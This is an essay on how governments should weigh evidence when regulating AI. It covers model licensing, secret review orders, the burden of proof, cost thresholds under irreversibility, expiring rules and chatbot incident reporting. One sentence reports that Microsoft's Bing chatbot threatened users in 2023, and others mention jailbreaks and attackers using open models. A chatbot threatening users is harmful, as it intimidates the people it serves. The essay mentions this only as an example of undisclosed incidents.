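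Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which must satisfy the government before it sells a model. It can also produce good evidence, because officials can test the model with and without its safeguards while there is still time to change them. Users need not lose much if the 30-day review overlaps with the company's own testing. If it doesn't, and a newer model arrives every three months, they lose about a third of the time each model is the best available.

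A secret licence loses most of these advantages. Outsiders can't check whether the tests predict harm, and a company can't design for a threshold it doesn't know. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and also criticises it for coming after customers had started using the model. An official might reply that the government may need to act on a dangerous jailbreak before a hearing can be held. That supports an emergency power, but not permanent secrecy about how the government used it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

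Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open-weight models. The omission is understandable, because American officials can't expect much voluntary cooperation from Chinese developers. It does mean that the government checks models whose makers can still monitor users and tighten filters, but not the open-weight models that an attacker can download and nobody can recall.

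### Who must prove the case

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made the best-known case for caution about new rules, arguing that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", there should be strong evidence of the risks behind it. In a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues added that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

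Active Site's biology trial shows why this caution is reasonable. A legislature relying on the virologists' forecasts would have greatly overestimated how much the models in the trial helped novices.

But waiting for evidence can also fail. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reasonably judged the hacking risk from open models to be low, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers were using such models to break into networks. A government that had waited for proof would have had it only after people had been harmed.

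*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for the industry or received funding from it.

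Dangers without a precedent are especially easy to miss. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth. At the usual 95% confidence level, nine successes in nine flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, and note that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations that the 2024 article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is weaker, because by the 1960s the industry was trying to obscure strong scientific evidence that smoking kills, and such evidence may not exist for some AI dangers. Companies can also profit from exaggerating danger if the resulting rules keep out smaller rivals.

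The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues object mainly to postponing rules that would make companies more open, and Bommasani's group reserves its highest standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. Under either position, a government could require incident reports now and demand much better evidence before it bans a product.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) concedes that there is little evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm across the population, but it recommends legislation because some individual cases are so severe. It also thinks voluntary promises largely failed with social media. These are good arguments for the incident reports it proposes, which don't directly burden users, but much weaker ones for another of its options, a default chatbot that avoids personal pronouns such as "I",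 because that would change the product for every user based on the same limited evidence.

### When irreversibility shifts the burden

How much proof to demand depends on how much harm each kind of error would do and how long it would last. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and prevents $200 million of harm a year if the danger is real, but none if it isn't. Research will settle the question in a year. Acting now is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 25% chance of being real, because at 25% the expected benefit equals the rule's cost. A government that insisted on 95% certainty would be treating the adoption of an unnecessary rule as far worse than the failure to adopt a necessary one.

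The threshold changes if one of the errors outlasts the year.

| | Legislators repeal a needless rule after a year | A needless rule stays for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm stops once the rule arrives** | 25% | 77% |
| **One unprotected year causes ten years of harm** | 2.5% | 20% |

When a mistake would be hard to reverse, the burden of proof can shift in either direction. If a needless rule would stay in force for ten years and waste $500 million, its supporters need much stronger evidence. But if one year without the rule would cause $200 million of harm in each of the next ten years, waiting could cost $2 billion, and even a small chance that the danger is real justifies acting.

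The risk of irreversible harm supports stricter tests before a company publishes a model's weights than before it releases a model on its own servers, where it can still tighten the filter. It also supports early action against engineered epidemics, if there is some real evidence of danger. Safeguards can do irreversible damage too, since repealing an age-check law wouldn't recover leaked identity photos. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained such photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had handled for purposes such as appeals over age checks.

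US drug approval is a rare case where researchers have estimated both the harm from approving dangerous drugs and the harm from delaying good ones. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law that used fees from drug companies to speed up reviews. They estimated that faster access gained patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. Even on the least favourable figures, the faster reviews produced a net gain of about 84,000 years.

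That result doesn't show that governments should approve AI models with little scrutiny. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, while a model that helped start an epidemic would harm people who had never used it. AI regulators could copy the way data is collected on drugs. Trials measure what happens to patients, doctors report side effects after approval, and researchers can see when a delayed drug reaches the market. AI regulators have little comparable information about the harm from allowing dangerous models or delaying useful ones.

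### Rules that produce evidence

Legislators can write rules that supply some of it, most simply by including an expiry date. In the example above, a rule that lapses after a year unless legislators renew it needs only a 25% chance of danger to justify it, compared with 77% for a rule that stays for ten years regardless. The date has to leave enough time to collect results, and legislators have to look at them. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a rule will end soon. Congress renewed some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act several times before they lapsed in 2020.

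A staged rollout can show whether a rule works before it applies to everyone. California requires break reminders for minors every three hours, while JCOTS suggests them every two hours for all users, and little evidence supports either interval. A law could require companies to randomly assign adult users to reminders every two hours, every three hours or not at all for six months, then report how long people used the chatbot and, for volunteers, how lonely they felt. This would be cheap and safe, though the same method wouldn't be acceptable for crisis referrals.

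National rules can eliminate useful comparisons between states. JCOTS describes a bill in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, that would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The bill would also require break reminders and crisis referrals nationwide and bar states from making their own laws on these matters. Researchers might not learn what effect the reminders had, because there would be no state without them for comparison. Staggering the rule's start dates by state would help, unless companies introduced the required features everywhere at once.

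Reporting requirements should cover both false alarms and missed crises. JCOTS wants companies to tell the state how many crisis referrals their chatbots make, when the chatbots respond badly to a crisis, and what users complain about. It also proposes reviewing after one year how useful the reports have been. These are good ideas, but a count of referrals doesn't show how many people needed one. A state could require reviewers to read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations, with names removed. If 870 turned out to be harmless, the share of all flagged conversations that were harmless would probably be between 85% and 89%. Reviewers would also need to sample conversations that the system did not flag, to estimate how many people in crisis it missed.

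Companies will resist producing figures that plaintiffs can use against them, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to look for its own mistakes. A law could reduce that problem by punishing concealment heavily and giving limited protection to companies that promptly report and fix their errors. The six signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could begin such sampling without a new law if the companies give them the records and let them publish the totals.
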